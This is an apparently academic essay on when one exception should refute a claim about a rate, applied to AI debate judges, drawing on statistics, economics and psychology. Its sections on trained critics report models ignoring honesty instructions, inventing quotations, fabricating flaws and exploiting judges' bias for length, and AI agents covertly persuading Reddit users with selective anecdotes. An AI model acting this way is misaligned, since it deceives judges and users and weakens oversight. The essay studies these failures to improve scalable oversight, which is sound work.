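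The decision requires a line between improbable and too improbable, and Popper argues that its exact position matters less as the evidence grows. Suppose we reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair if it lands heads so often that a fair coin would match it only once in 1,000 trials. In a trial of 100 tosses, that takes about 66 percent heads. If we insist on one in a million instead, it takes about 74 percent. In a trial of a million tosses, the two limits are about 50.15 and 50.24 percent, so the choice between them hardly matters.

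Popper also requires that the deviation be reproducible. All the molecules of a gas might gather by chance in one part of their container, but no physicist could make that happen again at will, so a single report of it would not refute the theory. If people can repeatedly produce the same departure from the predicted frequency, they should reject the prediction. One startling complaint file is therefore not enough to reject the 90 percent figure. But if the judge draws 100 complaints at random and finds 40 bad, then draws another 100 and finds about 40 again, the figure is practically falsified. If only 10 percent of complaints were bad, a random 100 would include 40 or more bad ones less than once in 100 trillion draws.

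An observation does not falsify a hypothesis merely because the hypothesis makes it improbable. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the most probable result is exactly 500,000 heads, yet its probability is only about 0.0008. Any particular result is improbable when there are so many possible ones. In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a rule that avoids this problem by comparing a result with the others the hypothesis allows. A result counts against the hypothesis only if it is far less probable than the most probable result and belongs to a set of results that are improbable even taken together. By this rule, 500,000 heads does not count against the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but 505,000 does, because it is more than a billion billion times less probable. In a 1972 note, Popper called Gillies's paper a most important contribution to the problem.

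Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about how to choose such a set of results. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) reports the statistician Jerzy Neyman's objection that many different sets are improbable under the same hypothesis, and two rules based on different sets can give opposite verdicts on the same data. Neyman and Egon Pearson preferred the set that is most probable if the hypothesis is false. But a hypothesis can be false in many ways, and usually no single set is best for all of them.

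*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* therefore asks which hypotheses data could refute before asking when they have done so. It calls a hypothesis falsifiable if, for any limit we set on the risk of wrongly rejecting it, some method stays within that limit and, if the hypothesis is false, becomes practically certain to reject it as the sample grows. "This coin is fair" is falsifiable, but "this coin is biased" is not, because no sample can distinguish a fair coin from one with a small enough bias. Similarly, "each complaint has at least a 90 percent chance of proper handling" is falsifiable, but "more than a 90 percent chance" is not, because no sample can distinguish a chance of exactly 90 percent from one very slightly higher.

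*From Observations to Hypotheses* rejects falsifying rules altogether, arguing that an observation can be improbable under a hypothesis without making the hypothesis improbable. Its example is an HIV test that detects every infection but sometimes gives a healthy person a positive result. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is infected and that a healthy person has only a 1 in 500 chance of testing positive. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag one infected person and about two healthy ones, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive is still probably healthy.

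Mayo objects to judging claims by the probabilities of hypotheses or by likelihood ratios. Evidence that fits a 40 percent rate better than a 10 percent rate does not refute the 10 percent rate, since both may be wrong. Refuting a claim this way requires adding a rule, such as rejecting any claim whose probability falls below 5 percent, and showing that the rule is not often wrong.

The judge can treat the double-charged customer the same way under either approach. Her complaint would be unsurprising if the claim were true, because even a random draw would produce an exception one time in ten, and a search of 50 files would almost always produce one. No sensible falsifying rule would reject the claim because of it, and the likelihood ratio after such a search is 1.005.

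### When one exception should count for more

A single exception is much stronger evidence against a claim that allows almost no exceptions. Suppose the agent had reported that the company handled 99.99 percent of the 10,000 complaints correctly, which allows one exception, and the judge's rival hypothesis is that 1 percent were exceptions. If a complaint picked at random turns out to be an exception, it favours the rival by 100 to 1. The ratio is still about 79 to 1 if the critic read 50 complaints to find an exception, and about 10 to 1 if the critic read 1,000, because either search would probably have found nothing if the claim were true.

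As a rough guide, the judge can multiply the number of complaints the critic read by the exception rate the claim allows. The result is how many exceptions the critic should have found if the claim is only just true. After 50 complaints, that is 0.005 for the 99.99 percent claim and 5 for the 90 percent claim. The judge should take the exception seriously if the result is far below 1, and can almost ignore it if the result is 3 or more.

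Small groups also leave little room for exceptions. In a branch that received 10 complaints, "at least 90 percent" allows one exception, and a second refutes the claim. In a branch that received nine, it allows none, because eight out of nine is 89 percent. With so few cases, a percentage can make a claim seem to allow more exceptions than it does. One exception can also be decisive when a bare majority depends on every item counted, and the protocol of Li and colleagues lets a debater challenge that weakness directly.

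An exception can also reveal a cause that affects many other cases. Suppose the double-charged customer attached a bank statement to prove she had paid twice. The critic investigates why she kept getting the same form letter and finds that the company's software sends it and closes the file whenever a customer attaches a bank statement. If 1,300 complaints came with bank statements, the company probably mishandled far more than 1,000. The judge has to check that the software works this way, that it did so all year and that staff did not reopen the files and pay refunds later. It no longer matters how many files the critic read to find her, because the case against the claim now rests on the software and the 1,300 attachments. If a clerk had mistyped her account number instead, her complaint would be little evidence about anyone else's.

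Mayo describes how researchers found the cause of kuru, a fatal brain disease that spread among the Fore people of New Guinea when they ate dead relatives. Biologists then believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the material of genes. But treatments that destroy viruses did not stop the agent behind kuru and related diseases, while substances that destroy proteins did. Stanley Prusiner concluded that the agent was a misfolded protein, which he called a prion. Biologists accepted this only after experiments transmitted the disease to animals. The old belief covered every infectious agent, so one genuine exception was enough to refute it, but researchers still had to show that the exception was genuine. Understanding the cause also let them explain other diseases, including mad cow disease.

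Sometimes the decision depends on the worst harm, and the rate hardly matters. Suppose one customer wrote that a heater had caught fire, and the company sent a form letter and kept selling the heater. If the other 900 mishandled complaints cost customers $20 each, they lost $18,000 in total, and one house fire could easily cost more. The judge should find that the agent's claim is true but still tell the manager to act on the heater at once. The critic's search for the worst case helps here, because a random sample of 100 complaints would miss that letter 99 times in 100.

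Exceptions can also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 complaints were in Portuguese and the company mishandled all of them, along with 100 of the 9,200 in other languages. That makes 900 exceptions, so the company handled 91 percent of complaints correctly and the agent's claim is true. The company handled 98.9 percent of the complaints in other languages correctly, which is even better than the claim suggests, but the claim is useless to someone about to complain in Portuguese.

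One mishandled complaint in Portuguese is weak evidence about the overall rate, but it gives the judge a group to check. The judge could draw three more Portuguese complaints at random. If 9 percent of Portuguese complaints were mishandled, the same rate as for everyone else, the chance of all three being mishandled would be about 1 in 1,400. The judge should draw them after the critic names the group. A critic who can sort 10,000 files by language, product, month and branch will find some small group in which every complaint was mishandled by chance, and only new cases can show whether the pattern is real.

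## How critics rewarded for exceptions choose their cases

Under Irving and colleagues' rule for AI debates, exposing one flaw is enough to win. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, debaters lose credit if they leave any opposing argument unanswered. The one-flaw rule keeps AI debates short. It is reasonable when the answer depends on every step, as a proof does, but the agent's report does not depend on any particular complaint.

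To deal with probabilistic arguments, Irving and colleagues proposed having debaters state their confidence in each point. They wrote that only experiments could show whether this would work, because people often find such arguments hard to judge.

### What the one-flaw rule pays for

Suppose a judge applies the rule literally to the agent's report, and the critic can search every file. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the judge rejects the report and 0 otherwise.

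| Complaints mishandled, out of 10,000 | Is "at least 90 percent" true? | Critic's reward under the one-flaw rule | Critic's reward if the count decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 900 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4,000 | No | 1 | 1 |

Under the one-flaw rule, the critic gets the same reward at all three companies, so training gives it no reason to read past the first bad file and find out how common the failures are.

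Even a judge who is only partly swayed by exceptions gives the critic an incentive to show them, and to show the worst ones. In the training method of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward is the share of eight judge votes that go against the answer. Suppose the critic would get one vote for showing a late reply, two for the double-charged customer, and five for a customer whose heater caught fire. Its rewards would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625 respectively. Each complaint is one exception and counts equally against the 90 percent figure, but training would teach the critic to look for the most severe complaints.

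Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them. The agent could then point out that the critic picked the heater fire from 10,000 files. This works only if the judge accepts that an accurate account of a real complaint can be misleading.

Developers sometimes write the one-flaw rule into the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues told their judge that one verified mismatch was enough to mark an answer incorrect. They were using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from examples and fills in a grid of coloured squares. One wrong square makes the whole grid wrong, so the instruction was correct for those puzzles. The same instruction would make a judge reject almost every true report about what a company usually does.

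### True objections that change nothing

Barnes and colleagues instead asked judges whether a claim together with an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. One debater defends the claim and the other raises the objection. In their example about counting primes, the objection contradicts the claim, so a judge who accepts the objection has to give up the claim.

The agent's report and the critic's objection about the double-charged customer can both be true. Together they are as accurate as the report alone and give the manager slightly more information, so a judge who follows the instruction could rule for the critic even though the report is correct.

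The agent's best reply is to concede. Under these rules, a conceded objection becomes part of the agent's argument, so the agent is now arguing that the company handled at least 90 percent of complaints properly and failed this customer. If the agent challenges the objection, the next round may be about that objection alone, and whoever loses that round loses the debate. An agent that disputes a genuine exception can therefore lose even when its original claim is true.

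A critic facing an accurate report is likely to lose, so even a weak exception is worth trying. Barnes and colleagues note that a debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10 percent chance of success. One reader of their write-up commented that the incentives depend on how much judges reward "being a correct stickler on irrelevant points".

### Why a well-informed critic shows an extreme case

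These incentives explain why a critic shows exceptions. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) explains why the critic chooses extreme ones, even if it is truthful and disagrees with the judge only slightly. The paper uses an economic model in which a sender knows many true cases and can show a receiver only one.

The model fits claims about averages most directly. Suppose the judge wants to estimate *θ*, the true average number of days the company takes to answer a complaint. The critic knows *n* complaints, each of which took *θ* days plus or minus some random amount. The critic shows the judge one of these complaints, which it cannot falsify, and the judge then gives an estimate, *a*.

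The judge wants the estimate to be right and loses (*a* − *θ*)², the square of the error. The critic wants the estimate to be too high by *Δ* and loses (*a* − *θ* − *Δ*)². Both know *n*, *Δ* and how widely the delays vary.

Suppose 10,000 delays are normally distributed with a true average of 20 days and a standard deviation of three days, so about two-thirds of them are between 17 and 23 days. The critic knows the average and wants the judge to believe it is 20.5 days.

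1. If the judge takes the complaint at face value, the critic shows one that took 20.5 days.
2. The judge expects this and subtracts half a day. The critic now does better by showing a complaint that took 21 days.
3. The judge subtracts a full day, so the critic moves to 21.5, and so on.

The escalation continues as long as the critic can find a complaint close to the delay it wants. With 10,000 complaints, it can do this until it reaches the longest delays, where only about four complaints took more than 30 days. There the critic aims for nearly 32 days, but the closest complaint it can find is on average half a day shorter. It had hoped to mislead the judge by that same half-day, so neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The critic shows a complaint that took about 31 days, and the judge subtracts about 11.

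Haghtalab and colleagues prove the general version of this result. In equilibrium, the distance between the case the critic aims for and the case it shows on average must equal *Δ*. When the critic has many cases, that distance is tiny except among the rare extremes, so even a small *Δ* leads the critic to aim for those extremes. As *Δ* grows, the critic's choice approaches its most extreme case. A critic rewarded only for winning gains nothing from an accurate estimate, so it behaves as if its *Δ* were very large.

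The judge's estimate in this model is right on average, because the judge knows how extreme the critic's case is likely to be and corrects for it. But the correction cannot be exact. The worst of 10,000 delays might be 30 days in one file and 33 in another, even if the average is 20 in both, and the judge cannot tell which file the critic searched. In this example the judge's estimate is typically off by more than half a day, whereas it would typically have been off by less than a minute if the critic had shown the complaint closest to the average.

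### Promising in advance

The critic would do better if it could bind itself before seeing the files. Haghtalab and colleagues split its loss into two parts:

critic's loss = variance of the case shown + (actual bias − bias the judge expects − *Δ*)²

The variance measures how much the case shown varies around its expected value, which limits how much the judge can learn from it. The second part is the temptation to persuade, which the critic can reduce, once the judge's expectation is fixed, by choosing a case more biased than the judge expects.

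If the critic commits to a selection rule that the judge knows, the actual and expected biases are always equal. The second part of the critic's loss is then *Δ*² whatever the critic does, so the critic can reduce its loss only by reducing the variance, which the judge also wants. The best rule is to show the case closest to the critic's own estimate of the average, which Haghtalab and colleagues call the most representative anecdote.

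Without a binding commitment, the two biases are also equal in equilibrium, so the critic's loss still includes *Δ*², plus the higher variance of an extreme case. In the example, the critic's total loss is about two and a half times what it would have been with the commitment.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove this for large numbers of cases drawn from symmetric distributions with a single peak. But if there are only three cases and every value in a range is equally likely, a slightly biased choice can be more informative. They suggest that reputation can act as a commitment, for example when a newspaper's readers would punish it for abandoning balanced selection. An AI critic would need rules for selecting cases that are fixed before it starts searching.

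The damage from selecting cases depends on how extreme the rare ones are. If delays are normally distributed, the longest delay becomes more predictable as the number of cases the critic knows, *n*, grows, and a critic who knows enough cases tells the judge more than a friendly helper who knows a few. This never happens with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. Suppose two senders both know the true average but can communicate only by showing one complaint. The hostile sender picks the most extreme of a very large number, and the friendly sender picks the more typical of two. With a scale of one day, the hostile sender's complaint has a variance of about 1.64 and the friendly sender's about 0.5, so the judge learns more from the friendly sender. Harms to customers probably have long tails too, since most mishandled complaints cost a few dollars and a few cost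 thousands.

A real judge usually knows less than the one in the model. They may not know how many files the critic read, how widely the cases vary or how strongly the critic wants to win, and without those facts they cannot work out how much to subtract.

### What the judge can infer from cases the critic leaves out

In economics, *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses selective evidence using the example of a salesman who has *N* facts about a product and can conceal them but not misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

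The result changes if the buyer can take in only *k* of the *N* facts. Milgrom shows that in one equilibrium the salesman then reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the least favourable one reported. The salesman wants to sell more whatever the quality of the product, so he is closer than Haghtalab and colleagues' sender to a critic that only wants to win.

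A judge with time to read 100 complaints can reason the same way. If the critic has searched all the files and may show 100, the judge can assume that every complaint left out was handled at least as well as the mildest one shown. Suppose 60 of the 100 were handled in breach of policy and the other 40 were handled properly. Then the company mishandled 60 complaints out of 10,000, and the agent's claim is true.

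A critic that shows just the double-charged customer and leaves 99 places empty has almost conceded the debate only if showing more breaches would have increased its reward. Under the one-flaw rule it would not, so a critic with 4,000 breaches would also stop at one, and the judge learns nothing from the empty places.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a version of Milgrom's model with 414 students in New York. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. A balls made up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one, while D balls made up 10 percent of the red urn and 45 percent of the yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and all the drawn balls, and could show another student, the receiver, one of the balls, or up to three in some sessions.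 The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. The sender earned more the higher this estimate was, whatever the urn's true colour.

The theory predicts that as the pool of balls grows, the chosen ball eventually becomes almost uninformative. When senders could show one ball, the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer was 0.48 with a pool of one, 0.45 with ten and 0.05 with 50. Showing three balls from a pool of 50 raised the predicted correlation only to 0.24.

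Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues scored the balls like school grades, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D or for showing nothing. The average score rose from 2.31 when senders had one ball to 3.63 when they could choose among ten. It stayed at 3.61 with 50 balls, although the theory predicts a 4. This was partly because a minority of senders were what Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". These students showed their best balls when the urn was red but withheld balls that would mislead the receiver when it was yellow, which made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts.

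### What a trained critic learned to do

In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to act as an "Honest Broker", which meant confirming correct solutions and criticising only flaws that mattered. In another, they instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did under either set of instructions, because the reward for defeating the solution outweighed the instruction to be honest.

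The critic settled on two main tactics. One was to point out steps the solution had really skipped or claims it had not justified, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about the problem's wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes but sometimes won a few, and the critic received a reward for those votes.

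Kenton and colleagues also describe many "silly, surface level" attempts at persuasion. The critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because it contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

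Length was an even bigger problem. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques over a limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words in different runs, but did not restrict the critic's hidden reasoning. They think a critic trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

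With the limit in place, debate raised the solver's best accuracy on problems outside the training set to 74.7 percent, from 72.6 percent when it trained without a critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal by the solver brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

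The critic may have been able to recognise correct solutions even though it quibbled with them. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that persuading this judge of the truth was harder than finding mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

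### The case for an aggressive critic

Kenton and colleagues argue that a critic can be useful without being fair. They discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only through its effect on the solver. They compare it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt, and accept that it may lie. On this view, the critic's advantage makes training cautious, because the solver has to write solutions that withstand whatever objection comes next.

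Some of their results support this argument. In one experiment they told both players to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as without those instructions. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not train alongside the solver, debate did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

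They also acknowledge that the shouting does not inspire confidence, and that a word limit may cut off good objections that need more explanation.

The argument works only if the solver can get a better verdict by doing better work. In mathematics it can, because a solution with the right answer has no fatal flaw for the critic to find, and a judge who checks an invented flaw will see that it isn't there. But an agent reporting on complaints can't prevent the criticism by doing better work. The double-charged customer's file is genuine, so the critic can cite it however carefully the agent reviews the complaints.

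Under the one-flaw rule, the agent can protect itself only by changing what it claims. A single exception defeats "at least 90 percent", and lowering the claim to "at least 50 percent" doesn't help. "The company handled some complaints properly" is safe, because one badly handled complaint doesn't seem to contradict it. The agent might also define "handled" so loosely that hardly any file counts as an exception. The pressure that improves a mathematical solution would therefore lead the agent to write reports that are true but useless to the manager.

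Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where one error can decide the verdict, and they name tasks without a checkable answer as the most important open question. Their judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer. An objection to the skipped step is then true but irrelevant to the verdict, much like an exception that doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens. Yet the judge found objections of this kind the convincing ones.

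### False and trivial objections in other systems

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and also found that the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, according to Kenton and colleagues. The solver became more accurate even as the exploitation grew worse.

A critic can invent flaws even if it isn't rewarded for refuting the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to grade mathematical proofs and list their faults. Its reward depended on whether its grade matched an expert's, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low grade while listing problems that did not exist.

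The developers added a second model to check whether the problems the first one reports exist and whether they justify the grade. Checking the double-charged customer's file shows only whether her problem exists. Her complaint does not justify rejecting the report.

Persuasive AI systems also use single cases to suggest that something is common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments that AI agents posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the agents between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling the forum's users. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge chose which one to publish.

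In 43.8 percent of the comments, the agent implicitly used vivid or recent individual cases as evidence of how common something was. In 20.4 percent, it generalized from a few cases. One agent, arguing that a user's view amounted to intellectual aristocracy, claimed to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

A language model classified the comments and agreed closely with two human raters on a test sample. Jaidka and Ahmed had used that sample to refine their definitions, so the model may be less accurate on the other comments. They also did not measure how often human users of the forum argue from single cases. The tactic was common among the agents in their data, but they did not establish that the agents used it more than people do or that the contest among 16 replies favoured it.

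## How human and model judges respond to a single exception

Searching for an extreme case helps a critic only if judges give that case more weight than it deserves. Since at least 1980, psychologists have tested how single cases affect people, and AI researchers have recently run related tests on language models. These experiments tested parts of this situation: a vivid story, a rule with known exceptions, a one-sided selection of cases, or evidence that points both ways. None of them gave a judge a claim like "at least 90 percent" and had an opponent answer it with one exception.

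### One vivid story

In 1980 the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a story about one woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing. The story made attitudes toward welfare less favourable. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, this happened whether readers had heard that she was typical or atypical.

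If judges react the same way, the agent gains little by replying that the double-charged customer's case is unusual. But the experiment measured attitudes, and people can think worse of a welfare system for allowing one bad case while still believing such cases are rare. Likewise, a manager could think less of the complaints department after reading the four form letters and still accept the 90 percent figure.

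Later studies disagreed about whether a story or a statistic persuades people more. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that the answer depends on how emotionally engaged people are. Anecdotes had more influence when the issue involved a severe threat, concerned health or affected the person making the judgment. Statistics had more influence when the issue involved a mild threat, was unrelated to health or affected other people.

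These results suggest that most judges would find the agent's percentage more persuasive than her letters, because a double charge is a small loss to a stranger. A critic would do better to show a complaint about a heater that catches fire, because the threat is severe and a judge who owns the same heater is personally affected.

Freling and colleagues compared how persuasive the two kinds of evidence are. They didn't test whether a judge who already has a correct percentage gives it up after seeing an exception. Their result is a reason to worry most about frightening cases, but we can't use it to estimate how often a judge would reject a true claim.

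### People who go by counterexamples

Some people may be more likely than others to treat one exception as decisive. In *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?*, Markovits (2024) reviews research that uses a short test about an imaginary planet to divide people into "Counterexample" and "Statistical" reasoners.

In each problem, test-takers read a rule of the form "if P, then Q", learn that Q is true and decide whether it follows that P is true. It does not follow, because Q might have some other cause. They also see the results of 1,000 observations from the planet. In five of the problems, P was present in about 90 percent of the cases where Q was, and in the other five, in about 50 percent. Statistical reasoners accept the conclusion more often in the 90 percent problems. Counterexample reasoners reject it in all ten, since even the 90 percent problems contain about 100 cases of Q without P.

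On average, counterexample reasoners score higher on tests of intelligence, open-minded thinking and the ability to resist a quick wrong answer. Under time pressure, many of them switch to judging by frequencies. So a judge who rejects a claim after one exception may be applying a strict standard that works well in logic, rather than being careless or rushed.

That standard would be wrong for the agent's report, which allows 1,000 exceptions. The test does not show that Counterexample reasoners would make this mistake, because participants judged only whether a conclusion follows, not whether something is true in at least 90 percent of cases. Another result suggests they might, however. Researchers also gave people problems in which the conclusion does follow: if P then Q, P is true, so Q is true. When the observations included exceptions to the rule, Counterexample reasoners accepted this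 valid conclusion less often than Statistical reasoners did. They let the exceptions override a rule they had been told to assume.

Psychologists also disagree about how people in general handle rules with exceptions. According to probabilistic theories, people estimate how likely a conclusion is. According to the rival theory of mental models, they imagine possible situations and look for one in which the conclusion fails. Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda (2025), in *Reasoning beyond clicks*, suspected that many experiments had favoured the probabilistic theories by asking for answers on a rating scale, which prompts people to express a degree of belief. They therefore let people answer in writing, however they liked.

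In the first experiment, 20 people answered 24 questions. For one question, they read that a phone rings if someone calls its owner and that someone had called, then decided whether the phone rings. Two assistants sorted the answers. About 30 percent were certain, 42 percent expressed doubt by naming a specific exception, and 29 percent expressed doubt with a word such as "probably". In a second experiment, 37 people answered the same questions without the if-then rule. Nearly half of their answers named an exception, and about 23 percent used only a word such as "probably".

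The pattern was clearest for rules that people thought held almost 90 percent of the time, which makes it relevant to the complaints. In the first experiment, 38 percent of answers about these rules named an exception, while 17 percent used words of probability. Exceptions seem to come to mind easily even when people know they are uncommon.

Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda take this as a challenge to the probabilistic theories, but the way they sorted the answers weakens that challenge. They counted an answer as probabilistic only if it named no exception, so "Usually, unless the phone is switched off" counted as a counterexample answer even though its writer was also judging a frequency. Some participants named an exception and accepted the conclusion anyway, as a judge should with the double-charged customer. The participants also thought of the exceptions themselves, whereas the judge receives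 one from a critic arguing against the claim.

### Guessing a rate from selected cases

Economists have tested more directly for selection neglect, which means failing to allow for how the cases one sees were chosen. The experiment closest to the judge's problem is in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022).

Each participant had an urn of 100 red and blue balls and knew that 10, 40 or 60 of them were red, each equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, returning each to the urn before the next draw. It showed the participant every red ball but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many balls in the urn were red and could win 10 euros for a correct guess. If red balls stand for mishandled complaints, the computer is like a critic who shows every bad file and only a few good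 ones.

| Red balls in the urn | Average number drawn in ten rounds | Average number shown | Red share of the balls shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 red, 45 blue | 5 red, 4.5 blue | 53% |
| 40% | 20 red, 30 blue | 20 red, 3 blue | 87% |
| 60% | 30 red, 20 blue | 30 red, 2 blue | 94% |

Even an urn with 10 percent red balls typically looks more than half red. Anyone who knows the rule can correct for it by counting each blue ball shown as ten. For the first urn, that gives 5 red balls and 45 blue ones, or 10 percent red.

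López-Pérez and colleagues split 186 students into three equal groups. One group knew the exact rule for showing balls, another knew only that some drawn balls would stay hidden, and the third heard nothing about hidden balls. Guesses of 60 percent should have made up about a third of the total. They made up 31 percent in the group that knew the rule, but 53 percent in the one with the vague warning and 57 percent in the one with no warning.

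The warned students had another clue, because they often saw samples that were almost entirely red although they knew that no urn was more than 60 percent red. Yet they grew more confident from round to round, and they were about as confident as the students who knew the rule. López-Pérez and colleagues conclude that people can correct for selection when they know exactly how it works, but otherwise simplify the problem by treating the cases they see as a random sample.

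This is closely relevant to statistical claims because the students were estimating a rate. It also suggests that a critic does not need a vivid case, since a red ball doesn't provoke strong feelings. But the students had no opponent to warn them about the selection and no earlier estimate such as the agent's 90 percent. Most of them also saw many balls, and a single complaint may mislead a judge less than a long run of complaints would.

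In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found that many people fail to account for how the evidence they see was selected, even when they know the selection rule. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added numbers from the other side only if fewer than three of the remaining numbers matched their guess.

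Suppose a participant sees 130 and guesses "above", and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must both be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. In a control group, the screen also showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number, so participants had the same information without working it out.

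The two groups gave clearly different estimates, and the people who had to work out the hidden numbers skewed theirs toward the visible ones. Among those who answered consistently enough to classify, 87 percent either fully corrected for the hidden numbers or ignored them. An average over many judges could therefore hide a split between those who discount the critic's complaint properly and those who don't discount it at all.

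Enke then tested why people ignored the hidden numbers. In one version, the computer hid numbers at random and told participants the expected average of the hidden numbers, so there was no selection to correct for. Many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. In another version, Enke made the visible numbers harder to average but kept the hidden ones just as easy to work out, and participants neglected the hidden numbers more. Both results suggest that people often didn't think of the hidden numbers, especially when the visible ones took effort. Reading a long complaint file also takes effort, so a judge focused on the customer's four letters may not think about the other 9,999 files.

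Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game in which people learned from the results of others. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This may be because good investors carry out only promising projects, so their visible results make investing look safer than it is. For a similar reason, a skilled critic may mislead people more than a clumsy one.

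### How language models react to exceptions

Early evidence gave little reason to expect model judges to handle exceptions more consistently than people. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested seven open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, that are now several generations old. They asked each model whether statements such as "Birds fly" were true. When a model accepted a statement, they told it about an exception, such as that penguins don't fly, and asked again.

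All seven models agreed with general statements significantly less often when shown an exception. Leidinger and colleagues also ran the test with abstract statements such as "Birds have property P", followed by an exception such as "Eagles do not have property P". After these exceptions, four of the models never agreed with the general statement.

Leidinger and colleagues repeated the test with a supporting example ("Owls fly") and with irrelevant statements, such as one about lions' manes, and agreement again fell significantly. On the abstract statements, Mixtral agreed less than 10 percent of the time after a supporting example, and five of the seven models agreed less than 20 percent of the time after an irrelevant one. Only OpenHermes kept its agreement above 85 percent on both sets of statements after irrelevant information. For some of the abstract statements, such as "Birds have property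 P", it changed its answer only when given an exception.

Most of the models may have taken any repeated question as a hint to change their answer, so the drop after an exception does not show that they gave the exception too much weight. Without the tests using owls and lions, a reader would have concluded that the models treated "birds fly" as a claim about all birds. Tests of a model judge on the complaints should include the same controls, with the critic sometimes showing a well-handled complaint or an unrelated document.

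The statements in this experiment were generics, so a model that rejected one after being given an exception was not contradicting a stated percentage. For the abstract statements, the models also had no information about property P except that eagles lack it, whereas they have a lot of information about birds and flying.

Research from 2025 and 2026 on newer models gives a more mixed picture. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. In one pattern, the premises are that heavy blocks are on the table, that blocks A and B are heavy, and that A is not on the table. The conclusion is that B is on the table. The exception, A, should not stop anyone from applying the general rule to B. Similarly, a judge should recognize that after one mishandled complaint, it can still be reasonable to expect that the company handled the next one properly.

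Several leading models did well on these patterns overall, although performance varied widely. Asking the better models to reason step by step before answering often lowered their accuracy, by about 11 percent on average. Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning in the hope of a more careful verdict, but this evidence suggests they should test whether doing so helps with claims that allow exceptions.

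Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models to rate generics and the properties they describe. Like people, the models accepted a generic more readily if the property was common in the group or set the group apart from others. The models could also identify dangerous or otherwise striking properties, but this hardly affected whether they accepted a generic. Acceptance depended most on whether they judged the statement factually true.

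A model judge may therefore be less likely than a person to accept "this company keeps its customers' money" just because it sounds alarming. But Abassy and colleagues did not show the models any exceptions or arguments, so we can't infer from their result how a model judge would respond to a critic.

### Choosing a side when the evidence is mixed

A judge who looks at many complaints will see some that support the agent's claim and some that seem to count against it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested how model judges handle mixed evidence. The judges read a claim and a set of evidence, then answered "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Xu counted how often they answered "supports" or "refutes" for 150 claims that the creators of a fact-checking dataset had labelled as conflicting.

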